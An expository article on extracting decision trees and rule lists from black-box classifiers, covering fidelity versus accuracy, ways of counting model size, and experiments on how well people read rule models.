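# Limiting the Number of Rules in Models Extracted from Black Boxes

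## Black-box models and the rules extracted from them

Rule extraction is a family of machine-learning methods that replace a predictive model nobody can read with a decision tree, or a collection of if-then rules, that imitates it. The model is usually a classifier, which takes the recorded features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and predicts which of a few classes the case belongs to, such as applicants who will repay and those who will not. A learning algorithm builds the model from training data, which consists of past cases labelled with their true class. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on extraction from neural networks and dated the first method to 1988. Many more methods followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, but it has returned with the wider concern about opaque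 models.

A black-box model is one whose predictions a person cannot trace by reading it. A neural network is the standard example, because what it has learned is stored in a large number of numerical weights. A random forest consists of many decision trees that vote on each case. A person may be able to read any one tree, but the forest can still be a black box because there are so many of them. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) uses forests of 500 trees. If each tree in such a forest had only four end points, the forest would hold 2,000 rules, and every prediction would depend on 500 of them.

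A white-box model is written in a form that people can read, here a decision tree or a collection of rules. Some white-box models are also simulatable, meaning that a person can work through them to a prediction in reasonable time. Mairhöfer and colleagues call a tree fitted to a black box's predictions a "surrogate model" and keep "rule extraction" for methods that return a collection of rules. Older work uses "rule extraction" for both, which is convenient because a tree is easy to rewrite as rules.

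A readable model lets its user check its logic, decide whether to trust its predictions, and make sure that it does not discriminate, according to *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021). *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes what can go wrong when people cannot read a model's logic. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a flaw that good test scores can hide. At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, a program that screened applicants in the 1970s and 1980s had no field for ethnicity, but it inferred ethnicity from surnames and places of birth and marked people down for it. A bank may also be legally required to tell a customer why it refused credit, as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart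 and Huber, 2020) points out.

One could also skip the black box and learn a white-box model directly from the data, which some researchers prefer for high-stakes decisions. But according to Arzamasov and colleagues, an accurate white-box model tends to need a large data set, which often isn't available.

### Rules, trees and lists

A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class". A condition, such as "income above 30,000", tests a single feature. A decision tree arranges conditions in a branching series. Each case starts at the top, takes one branch at every condition, and ends at a leaf, which gives the predicted class.

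Take an invented lender whose tree has four leaves. The test at the top is whether income is above 30,000. For applicants above that line, the next test is whether their debt is above 10,000. For the others, it is whether they have spent more than five years in their present job. The path from the top to each leaf is one rule, with every test on the way as a condition:

1. If income is above 30,000 and debt is at most 10,000, predict "repays".
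2. If income is above 30,000 and debt is above 10,000, predict "fails to repay".
3. If income is at most 30,000 and the applicant has more than five years in the job, predict "repays".
4. If income is at most 30,000 and the applicant has at most five years in the job, predict "fails to repay".

Every tree converts into rules in this way, though Burkart and Huber note that the reverse does not hold. Exactly one of the rules read off a tree applies to any given applicant. Rules from other learning algorithms may overlap or leave some cases uncovered, and then the model needs a convention for turning them into a prediction.

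In a decision list, the rules have an order, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. A list usually ends with a default class, which is the prediction for any case that no rule covers. The lender's tree can be rewritten as a list of two rules (rules 2 and 4 above) with "repays" as the default class, without changing its predictions. The rules in a decision set have no order. Suppose one rule is "if income is above 30,000, predict repays" and another is "if debt is above 10,000, predict fails to repay". An applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 15,000 satisfies both, so the set needs some way to settle the conflict, such as giving each rule a weight. Lists avoid this conflict but, as Guidotti and colleagues describe, a rule far down a list can't be understood on its own, because it applies only when none of the earlier rules do.

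### How extraction works

The most common procedure never looks inside the black box. Arzamasov and colleagues found that methods going back to 1994 differ mainly in a few replaceable parts, and they wrote the shared core as one algorithm:

1. Train a black-box model on the training data.
2. Fit a generator to the same data, that is, a statistical model of what cases look like, and draw new artificial cases from it.
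3. Run the black box on each new case and record its prediction as the label.
4. Fit a tree learner or rule learner to the labelled cases. The result is the extracted model.

Methods of this kind are called pedagogical because they treat the black box as a teacher who answers questions. The simplest version, which Mairhöfer and colleagues call "oracle coaching", leaves out the generator and relabels the training cases with the black box's predictions.

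The artificial cases matter because each split in a tree divides the data, leaving the learner very few examples for choosing the tests near the bottom. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, addresses this problem with a method called Trepan. Before choosing any test, Trepan gathers at least a set number of cases (1,000 in the paper's experiments), creating artificial ones to make up any shortfall. For a test below "income at most 30,000" in the lender's tree, it would invent applicants with incomes in that range and query the network about each of them. Trepan can create as many cases as it needs, but their labels are the network's predictions rather than records of whether real applicants repaid their loans.

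Generators differ in how realistic their cases are. Some draw each feature evenly between its lowest and highest observed value, which can yield a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Others follow the observed distribution more closely. The ALPA method generates cases mainly near the black box's decision boundary, where a small change in the features would change the prediction. Methods also differ in how they label the original training cases. Trepan replaces the true labels with the network's predictions, whereas Arzamasov and colleagues keep the true labels and add the artificial cases.

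The other main approach, called decompositional, derives rules from the weights inside a network. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, explain that each unit adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the sum exceeds a threshold, the unit's bias. If we assume that every unit is either fully on or fully off, each unit amounts to a logical rule, and extraction becomes a search for combinations of inputs whose total weight is sure to exceed the bias. For example, a unit might have a bias of 3 and three yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 2: the applicant owns a home, has savings, and has a guarantor. Any two inputs together give 4, which exceeds the bias, but one alone does not, so the search returns three rules, one per pair. Towell and Shavlik's own method would combine these into a single "M-of-N" rule: if at least two of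 the three conditions hold, the unit is active.

The method then has to chain the rules for separate units into rules that give the network's output in terms of its inputs. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen) did this for networks with several hidden layers (the layers of units between input and output). Its algorithm fits a tree that describes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then describes each condition in that tree in terms of the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. It then substitutes the rules into one another and deletes those that contradict themselves.

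Decompositional methods can reveal intermediate features that a network has learned but that do not appear in the raw data. However, they are tied to one kind of model, and a plain search through combinations of inputs soon requires a lot of computation, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every input added to a unit. Towell and Shavlik designed their M-of-N method partly to reduce that computation. It groups inputs with similar weights and treats the members of a group as interchangeable. Pedagogical methods need only a model that returns predictions. Craven and Shavlik stress that Trepan does not require a particular network architecture or training method, and that it would also work on other opaque models. Some methods, called eclectic, combine the two approaches.

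### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted model can be right in two senses. It can agree with the black box, or it can agree with the facts. Write *b*(*x*) for the black box's prediction on a case *x*, *w*(*x*) for the extracted model's prediction, and *y* for the true class. Over a set of test cases that played no part in the training,

fidelity = (number of cases with *w*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)) ÷ (number of cases)

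accuracy = (number of cases with *w*(*x*) = *y*) ÷ (number of cases)

Suppose the lender's four-leaf tree was extracted from a black box, and ten more applicants serve as the test set. Income and debt are in thousands.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Black box | Extracted tree | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 4 | 3 | repays | repays | repaid |
| 2 | 45 | 18 | 2 | fails | fails | failed |
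| 3 | 24 | 2 | 9 | repays | repays | repaid |
| 4 | 19 | 6 | 1 | fails | fails | failed |
| 5 | 38 | 8 | 6 | repays | repays | repaid |
| 6 | 28 | 3 | 2 | fails | fails | failed |
| 7 | 90 | 12 | 15 | repays | fails | repaid |
| 8 | 29 | 1 | 4 | repays | fails | repaid |
| 9 | 33 | 9 | 1 | fails | repays | repaid |
| 10 | 61 | 25 | 7 | fails | fails | failed |

The tree and the black box agree on seven applicants (all but 7, 8 and 9), so fidelity is 70%. The tree matches the true outcome for eight, so its accuracy is 80%. The black box is right about everyone except applicant 9, so its accuracy is 90%. One can also compute fidelity for each leaf, as *ReasonX* (2026) does for surrogate trees. The leaf for rule 3 agrees with the black box on its single applicant, and each of the other leaves agrees on two of its three.

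Neither figure shows whether the tree is a sound explanation. Fidelity is estimated from a sample, so a tree with 100% fidelity on ten applicants could still disagree with the black box on an eleventh. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this empirical fidelity from the much stricter requirement that two models agree on every possible input. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce a black box's predictions while relying on different variables, a problem that bears directly on discrimination. If place of birth and postcode are correlated in the data, an extracted tree might test postcode where the black box used place of birth, and an auditor reading the tree would not see that place of birth was used.

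### Two aims

The black box wrongly predicted that applicant 9 would fail, and the tree got it right. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that whether such a difference is a defect in the tree or an improvement depends on the aim of extraction, and that researchers had been blurring two aims. If the aim is to explain the black box, the tree should reproduce its mistakes, and accuracy doesn't matter. If the aim is an accurate model that people can read, the black box is only a tool for building it, and fidelity doesn't matter. Researchers at the time usually sought both fidelity and accuracy, along with consistency between training runs and comprehensibility. Zhou showed that fidelity and accuracy cannot always rise together, because wherever the black box is wrong, a rule can match either the black box or the truth, but not both. In the lender's tree, for example, adding a test that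 splits the leaf for rule 1, so that people with at most two years in the job are classed as failures, raises fidelity to 80% but lowers accuracy to 70%.

There is evidence that the second aim is achievable. On a heart-disease data set of 303 cases, Craven and Shavlik's network had an accuracy of 84.5%, and the tree that Trepan extracted from it reached 81.8%, with a fidelity of 94.1%. C4.5, a standard tree learner trained directly on the true labels, reached 71.0%. Trepan's use of M-of-N tests does not seem to explain all of its gain over C4.5, since a learner with the same kind of test but no network to query reached only 74.6%. Trepan's trees were also more accurate than those of both learners on the other three data sets, although the difference was not statistically significant on one of them.

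A simple surrogate can have high fidelity to a network and still lose the network's advantage over simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found this in networks that predict a number instead of a class. Several of the surrogates predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

### What the procedure leaves open

Both aims require an extracted model that a person can read, but the procedure does not ensure this. Burkart and Huber define the fitting step as choosing, from a set of permitted models, the model *w* with the lowest average disagreement with the black box *b*. Only the choice of set limits the model's size. Their example, "decision trees of depth 3", includes such a limit. If the set contains all decision trees, a tree with a thousand leaves is chosen over one with ten even if it agrees with the black box only slightly more often.

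Standard software does not set a limit either. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, warns that its default settings produce "fully grown and unpruned trees" that can be very large. Mairhöfer and colleagues imposed common size restrictions on the methods they compared and describe these restrictions as their own additions, not as properties of all the methods.

The lender's tree is a small example of how increasing fidelity adds rules. After the split that captured applicant 9, two more would make the tree agree with the black box on applicants 7 and 8. Fidelity on the ten applicants would then be 100%, but the three splits would have increased the number of rules from four to seven. A real black box has far more than three such exceptions to capture. Arzamasov and colleagues found that many papers on extraction set no limit on the size of the extracted model,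 which in some cases had hundreds of rules.

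## Ways of counting the size of a rule model

The number of rules is only one measure of an extracted model's size. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers also use tree depth and the number of conditions as proxies for complexity. Which of two models counts as smaller can depend on the measure, even when both make identical predictions.

### The measures and their readers

Take a model with *k* rules, and let *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ be the numbers of conditions in them.

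- The number of rules is *k*. For a tree, this equals the number of leaves.
- The depth of a tree is the number of tests on the longest path from the top to a leaf.
- The length of a rule is its number of conditions, so the average length is (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ) ÷ *k*.
- The total number of conditions is *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ.
- The average number of conditions checked per case depends on the data as well as the model. For each case, count the conditions that a reader tests before reaching the prediction, then take the mean.

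*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) measures the complexity of a rule set by its total number of conditions, since a set can grow through more rules or longer ones. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) counts the conditions in a decision list and adds one for every rule, treating the default class as a last rule with no conditions. By that definition, the lender's decision list has size (2 + 1) + (2 + 1) + (0 + 1) = 7. The same list could also be described as two rules and a default, or as four conditions.

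The lender's model shows how much the measures can differ. It can also be written as a tree that tests debt first. Both branches then have to test income, and both have to test years in the job for applicants with low incomes, so this tree has six leaves. It gives every possible applicant the same prediction as the four-leaf tree and the list.

| | Tree testing income first | Tree testing debt first | Decision list |
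|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 4 | 6 | 3, with the default |
| Longest rule | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total conditions | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Average conditions checked | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The last row uses the ten applicants in the earlier test set and assumes that a reader stops checking a rule at the first condition that fails. The list has the fewest rules and conditions, but it takes the most checking per applicant because the reader has to go on to the second rule whenever the first does not match.

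Which measure matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who audits the lender's model for discrimination has to read all of it, so the number of rules and the total number of conditions matter. For an applicant who asks why the lender refused her, what matters is the length of one rule or, if she works out the prediction herself, the number of conditions she has to check. Guidotti and colleagues call these two kinds of understanding global and local interpretability.

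Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, measure effort by path length because they reason that people usually interpret predictions one at a time. They report the number of leaves separately. Their method improves accuracy at a fixed depth, but its trees have more leaves than those of the other single-tree methods they tested. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, objects to models that suit only the person with a single case. Zhang compares ordinary rule models to a dictionary in which customers look up their own case, and argues that a firm should be able to state its whole policy in one sentence, such as offering a promotion to customers who live in Chicago and have not bought anything for thirty days.

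### Converting between trees and rules

Depth is a loose guide to the number of rules. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth *D* with two branches at every test has at most 2 to the power *D* leaves, each of which gives one rule. A tree of depth 5 can have 32 rules, or as few as six if every test sends one of its branches straight to a leaf. Each rule in the full tree has five conditions, so a reader checks five to follow a single decision. Writing out all the rules takes 160 conditions, but a diagram of the tree contains only 31 tests because the rules share the tests near the top.

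Turning rules into a tree can be expensive. Suppose a model has two rules, each with three different yes-or-no conditions: "if A, B and C hold, predict fails to repay" and "if D, E and F hold, predict fails to repay". Its default class is "repays". The straightforward tree tests A, B and C in turn, and one leaf covers the cases in which all three hold. The first rule can also fail in three ways:

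1. A does not hold.
2. A holds but B does not.
3. A and B hold but C does not.

In each of these situations the tree still has to test D, E and F, which takes four leaves: one for a failure at each condition and one for the case where all three hold. The tree therefore has 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 leaves. It is six levels deep, and its 13 rules contain 54 conditions, compared with six in the original two rules. A third rule of the same kind would increase the tree to 1 + 3 × 13 = 40 leaves.

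Chiu attributes the problem to the structure of trees, which have only one branch for each answer to a test. Two rules that begin with the same conditions cannot both continue from the same branch, so the tree has to finish one before starting the other. Even two three-condition rules that share two conditions need a tree of depth four.

The applicant with a single case would not notice this growth. If each condition holds for half of all cases, independently of the others, a case needs the same number of checks on average, about 3.3, whether the reader uses the 13-leaf tree or works through the two original rules in order. The auditor, however, has to read 13 rules instead of two.

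### Order and overlap

A rule in a decision list is harder to understand than its length suggests, because it applies only when every earlier rule has failed. Suppose each rule has three conditions and no condition is repeated in the list. When the eighth rule decides a case, its own three conditions hold and at least one condition has failed in each of the seven earlier rules, so a full justification needs at least ten facts. The first condition to fail in each earlier rule could be any of three, which gives 3^7 = 2,187 combinations, and a straightforward conversion of the list to a tree would repeat the eighth rule under each one. The default class is an extreme case, since its justification consists entirely of failed rules. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) makes the same point in statistical terms, noting that a list implicitly models interactions between the features in its rules.

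This dependence on order also keeps lists short. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eight cases and five yes-or-no features. If each condition and each rule counts as one, the smallest list that classifies all eight cases correctly has size 7, while the smallest decision set has size 11. The second rule in the list needs to test only B because the first rule has already handled every case with feature A, whereas in a set the same rule also needs the condition "not A".

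In return, a rule in a decision set can explain a prediction on its own, provided that all the rules that apply to the case agree. To allow for disagreement, Yu and colleagues define an explanation size for each case. If all the rules that apply predict the same class, the explanation size is their average size, since any one of them would do as an explanation. If they predict different classes, it is the sum of the averages for each class. The earlier applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 15,000 satisfied two conflicting rules, each with one condition and a size of 2, so the explanation has size 4.

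Ordinary counts do not reflect such conflicts. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) describes two decision sets that predict whether a friend will accept an invitation. Both contain the rules "if there is a good show on television, no" and "if it is a weekday, no". The third rule is "if there is a bad show and it is the weekend, yes" in the first set and "if the weather is warm and it is the weekend, yes" in the second. Each set has three rules and a total size of 7. The first set never contradicts itself, but the second predicts both yes and no for a warm weekend with a good show, and makes no prediction for a cold weekend with a bad one. To rule out a contradiction in a given case, a reader has to check every rule in the set, whereas the reader of a list can stop at the first rule that applies.

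### Conditions that a prediction does not need

The rules read off a tree can be longer than the reasons for its predictions. Suppose the lender predicts failure for any applicant with at least one of three warning signs: a missed payment, a tax debt or a past bankruptcy. A tree has to test for these one after another, so its last path to "fails to repay" is "no missed payment, no tax debt, a past bankruptcy", although the bankruptcy alone is enough.

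Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that no ordering of the tests avoids this redundancy. If any one of *m* features is enough for the prediction, every tree that computes the function exactly, including the smallest, has a path with *m* conditions where one would do.

Their remedy works on one path at a time. For each feature in turn, it drops the conditions on that feature and checks whether any path to a different class could now apply. If so, it restores them. The remaining conditions guarantee the prediction, and dropping any of them would lose that guarantee. The procedure took well under a second per tree on average.

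Izza and colleagues applied it to trees from two learning programs on 67 public data sets. In trees from Interpretable AI, which they limited to a depth of six, an average of 32.1% of paths contained at least one unnecessary feature. In trees from ITI, which tended to be deeper, the average was 46.9%. Trees built to be as small as possible had the same problem. In one published tree for the game of tic-tac-toe, only two of the five conditions on one path were necessary. In a very deep tree for thyroid data, a path of 40 tests had explanations of five or six features. Merging repeated tests of the same feature into a single range can account for part of a reduction that large.

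The paper concludes that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems too strong for someone who uses the tree to make a prediction, because they still have to perform the tests on the path. But for someone who wants the reason for a prediction, the length of a rule is only an upper limit on how long the explanation has to be.

### Different trees for the same function

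The lender's debt-first tree also has unnecessary conditions. Four of its six paths test debt, income and years in the job, but debt makes no difference for applicants with low incomes. Removing the debt condition from those four rules leaves two pairs of duplicates, and merging them gives back the four rules of the original tree. The order of the tests alone had raised the rule count from four to six.

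In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) call two trees predictively equivalent if they give the same prediction in every possible case. To measure how common this is, they collected all trees of depth three or less that scored close to the best one, using a score that combined errors with a penalty for each leaf. On the COMPAS data, which record whether people were arrested within two years of leaving prison, there were on average 12,785 such trees but only 2,135 different functions. On data about who would accept a shopping coupon, 666 trees computed 55 functions. Many of the duplicates differed only by a last split with the same prediction on both sides, which adds a rule without changing any prediction.

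To recognise duplicates, McTavish and colleagues gather the paths that lead to each class and reduce them to a smallest equivalent set of rules, using a logical simplification method from the 1950s. The size of that set might serve as a rule count that does not depend on how the tree is drawn, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, showed that the time and memory the method needs grow exponentially for some trees. Deciding whether two trees are equivalent is much easier, because it only requires comparing every path in one tree with every path in the other. The trees differ only if some case could satisfy a path in each tree and the two paths give different predictions.

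A smallest set of rules may also leave out some of the reasons for a prediction. In the lender's model, an applicant with a debt of at most 10,000 and more than five years in the job gets "repays" whatever her income. This is not one of the four rules, and if her income is missing, a reader following the original tree cannot get past the first test.

### What a rule count captures and misses

Some models use conditions more complicated than a simple test of one feature, but a rule count doesn't reflect the difference. Trepan's trees, for example, use M-of-N tests such as "at least five of these ten conditions hold." This is a single test, but replacing it would take 252 ordinary rules of five conditions each. The trees of Park and colleagues divide a feature into several ranges at once. A tree of depth four can have 81 leaves if every test has three branches, compared with 16 if every test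 has two.

Arithmetic can also replace rules. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) takes a classifier that predicts one class if 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ > 1 and the other class otherwise, and rewrites it as a decision list and as a decision set. If both features can only be 0 or 1, the inequality holds only when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. The list then needs one rule with two conditions, plus a default, while a set with rules for both classes needs three rules with four conditions in total. The formula has no rules, but it is not obviously easier to read.

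A rule count can also miss complexity in the leaves. Suppose the lender wants to predict the size of a loss instead of a class. Its tree might have a single test, of income, and two leaves, each containing a regression equation that sums ten weighted features. By rule count, this model is half the size of the lender's four-leaf tree. But an auditor would have to make sense of twenty weights, and an applicant would have to check one condition and then do ten multiplications. Adding the number of weights to the total number of conditions would not solve the problem, because the definitions don't specify how many conditions a weight should count as.

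Rule counts are much more useful for comparing models that have the same form and simple conditions. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared several methods that produce rules and found that the average rule generally had one to ten conditions. Rule length varied less between methods than the number of rules did. One method, RuleFit, had the most conditions in total on every data set, mainly because it produced so many rules. In that comparison, the number of rules was a fair guide to how much there was to read. However, the settings tested kept rule length within a similar range, so the result may not apply to methods that don't limit rule length.

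It is also less likely to hold when a learning algorithm tries to minimise the rule count. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* that earlier methods minimised the number of rules first and the number of conditions second, and often produced very long rules. Yu and colleagues minimised the total size instead. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, this gives significantly smaller models but takes more computation than minimising the number of rules.

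## Whether people need a short model to inspect it

The case for limiting the number of rules depends on claims about people as well as claims about algorithms. It has four premises:

1. The purpose of extraction is to let a person inspect the model.
2. Inspecting a model means following it to a prediction or reading all of it.
3. People do this worse as the model grows.
4. Extraction without a limit yields large models.

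If these premises are true, anyone who extracts a model for inspection needs to limit its size. The last premise is about learning algorithms. The others are about what people want from an extracted model and what they can do with it, and all of them are open to objections.

### Inspection by a person or a program

Reading a model can reveal flaws that test scores do not. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, describe a model for predicting pneumonia complications that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The test data had the same pattern, so a test score could not reveal the error, which researchers found by inspecting the model.

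Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people ask for interpretable models when the score that training maximises differs from what they care about in practice. For example, a hiring algorithm should choose productive employees ethically and legally, but ethics and legality are difficult to express as a formula.

But the inspector does not have to be a person. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted decision trees so that a program could prove things about them. Their black boxes were neural networks that had learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error, which action to take in each situation of a game or control task. Researchers call such a mapping from situations to actions a policy. The extraction method, VIPER, works in rounds:

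1. Let the latest tree play (in the first round, the network plays instead) and record the situations that come up.
2. Label each situation with the action that the network would take.
3. Draw a sample from all the situations recorded so far, favouring those in which a wrong action would cost the most.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. The sizes of the resulting trees varied enormously between tasks. (In a tree with two branches at every test, there is one more leaf than there are tests, so 769 nodes means 385 leaves.)

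| Task | Nodes | Leaves | What a program checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 2 | The pole stays nearly upright for ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | The paddle never misses the ball | Under 5 seconds |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | How far a situation can change before the action changes | Under 3 seconds per situation |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,879 | No check reported | |

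The first three trees performed as well as the networks, and the fourth came close. For comparison, a leading tool for verifying neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four situations from Atari Pong and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Larger trees take only moderately longer to check. An older extraction method needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong equally well, and each check on that tree took 36 to 40 seconds.

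None of this requires anyone to read 385 rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes VIPER's trees as explainable because the rules that led to an action can always be computed, but it does not class the deep ones as interpretable because people cannot do that computation themselves.

But a program can only answer questions that somebody has stated formally. Bastani and colleagues could prove that the paddle in simplified Pong never misses because they had an exact description of how the ball moves. They had no such description for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree always wins and instead checked its robustness in five situations. In the lender's case, a program could quickly check whether changing only the place of birth would ever change a prediction. But a program would not have found the asthma error unless somebody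 had already thought to ask about asthma. Reading a model is useful partly because the reader may notice things that nobody thought to ask about.

People also had a part in the Pong work. The first attempt at a proof failed because the program found a case in which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that had started close to the side of the screen. The researchers examined this case by hand, found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree to correct it. The proof then succeeded. (Lengthening the paddle also worked.) The original network did not have this flaw, although it may have had others. A proof about an extracted tree therefore covers the tree and not the black box, and is mainly useful to someone who intends to run the tree in the network's place.

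So the first premise is true of many uses of extraction, but not all. If only a program will examine the tree, the argument for limiting its size does not apply, except for the modest gain in speed.

### One prediction or the whole model

Lipton's account of simulatability includes two ways for a person to inspect a model. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton also proposes that a person should be able to take the input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A decision tree can meet the second requirement without meeting the first, because its total number of nodes may grow much faster than the path from the top to a leaf. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may take two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

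By either standard, a model is not readable just because it consists of rules. Lipton denies that rule systems and trees are intrinsically interpretable, and thinks that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lage and colleagues similarly note that a decision set with 5,000 rules will be much harder to simulate than one with five. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

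Few people would dispute that 5 rules are easier to inspect than 5,000, but that contrast doesn't establish how many rules are too many. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective and adds that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity "might only span several orders of magnitude", a range wide enough to include both 5 and 5,000.

A person checking one decision needs to follow only one path through the tree. Bastani and colleagues tried maximum depths from 4 to 16, so no path in their 385-leaf tree has more than 16 tests. Most people could work through 16 comparisons, though it would be tedious.

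That is an advantage of trees. In a decision list or decision set with 385 rules, checking a single prediction can mean going through all of them.

Even with a tree, a reader often needs more than one path to answer a question. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to verify that the score is correct, which takes one path, but also to argue about how it would change if the facts were slightly different. The lender's tree predicted that applicant 6, who had an income of 28,000 and a debt of 3,000, would fail to repay. To find out what it would have predicted if her income had been 31,000, she has to go back to the top and follow another path, which ends in "repays". To find every change that would have got her the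 loan, she may need most of the tree.

An auditor who suspects discrimination needs to inspect the whole model, and a program can do only part of the inspection. It can list every path that tests postcode, but a person still has to judge whether postcode is a proxy for place of birth, and that judgement may depend on what else the paths contain.

Both readings of the second premise are reasonable, but they support different limits. To follow one prediction in a tree, people need short paths. There is reason to limit the number of rules only if people need to read the whole model or use a list or set with many rules.

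### Experiments on model size

The most direct evidence that people do worse with larger rule models comes from Lage and colleagues. Their participants answered questions about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on existing knowledge. Each question came with a decision set the researchers had written by hand. One experiment in each domain varied the number of lines in the set (2, 5 or 10) and the length of each line's output (2 or 5 terms). A line could combine conditions with "or", so some lines would count as several rules under a stricter definition.

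Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they worked out a recommendation from the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right.

Each additional line in a decision set added about a second to the time people took to answer correctly (1.0 seconds for recipes and 1.2 for medicine), so ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than two. The paper's text describes this effect as statistically significant only for recipes, but its p-values indicate that it was significant only for medicine. The p-value was about 0.00001 for medicine and 0.003 for recipes, and the second is too large to be significant after correcting for the dozens of tests in the study. Participants also rated longer decision sets as harder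 to use, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale between two lines and ten.

Accuracy did not change significantly with the number of lines. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so any extra difficulty showed up as extra time. That is plausible, but the experiment still gives no evidence that people make more mistakes with larger models, only that they take longer. The participants were also better than average at this kind of reasoning. The researchers recruited 150 people for each experiment but analysed only 59 for recipes and 69 for medicine, mainly because many failed the practice questions.

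The number of intermediate concepts mattered more than the number of lines. In other experiments, Lage and colleagues varied how many of these concepts, which they call "cognitive chunks", the decision set used repeatedly. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier version of the research that used only the verification task, give an example in which one line defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and another line refers to "windy". Each additional concept added about six seconds. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the definition instead of using a name, although the researchers had expected names to help. Participants also did better with fewer, longer lines than with more, shorter ones.

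This result counts against using the number of rules as the measure of difficulty. It may also matter for decompositional extraction, which can describe a network through its intermediate features, because such a description could be compact and still take a long time to use. However, the concepts in the experiment were arbitrary and new to the participants, and Lage and colleagues say that familiar concepts might give a different result.

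Slack and colleagues measured the work required for a single prediction rather than the size of the whole model. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Each person worked out the prediction of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability) and a small neural network with three hidden units. They then said what each model would predict for a slightly different input. Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

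| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

To compare models of different kinds, the researchers counted the operations a computer performs to reach a prediction. A decision tree takes three operations per test and two at the leaf, so a path of five tests takes 17 and a path of ten takes 32. People needed more time as the number of operations rose. Accuracy clearly fell for decision trees as operations increased, but showed no clear trend for the other two models.

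This is better evidence than the alien experiments that people make more mistakes as the work increases, but it concerns long paths, so it does not show that a tree with short paths and many leaves would cause the same problem. Slack and colleagues also suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, which in a tree would mean a path of about 33 tests. But only the neural networks in the study were that large, and the researchers acknowledge that the type of model may have caused the difficulty.

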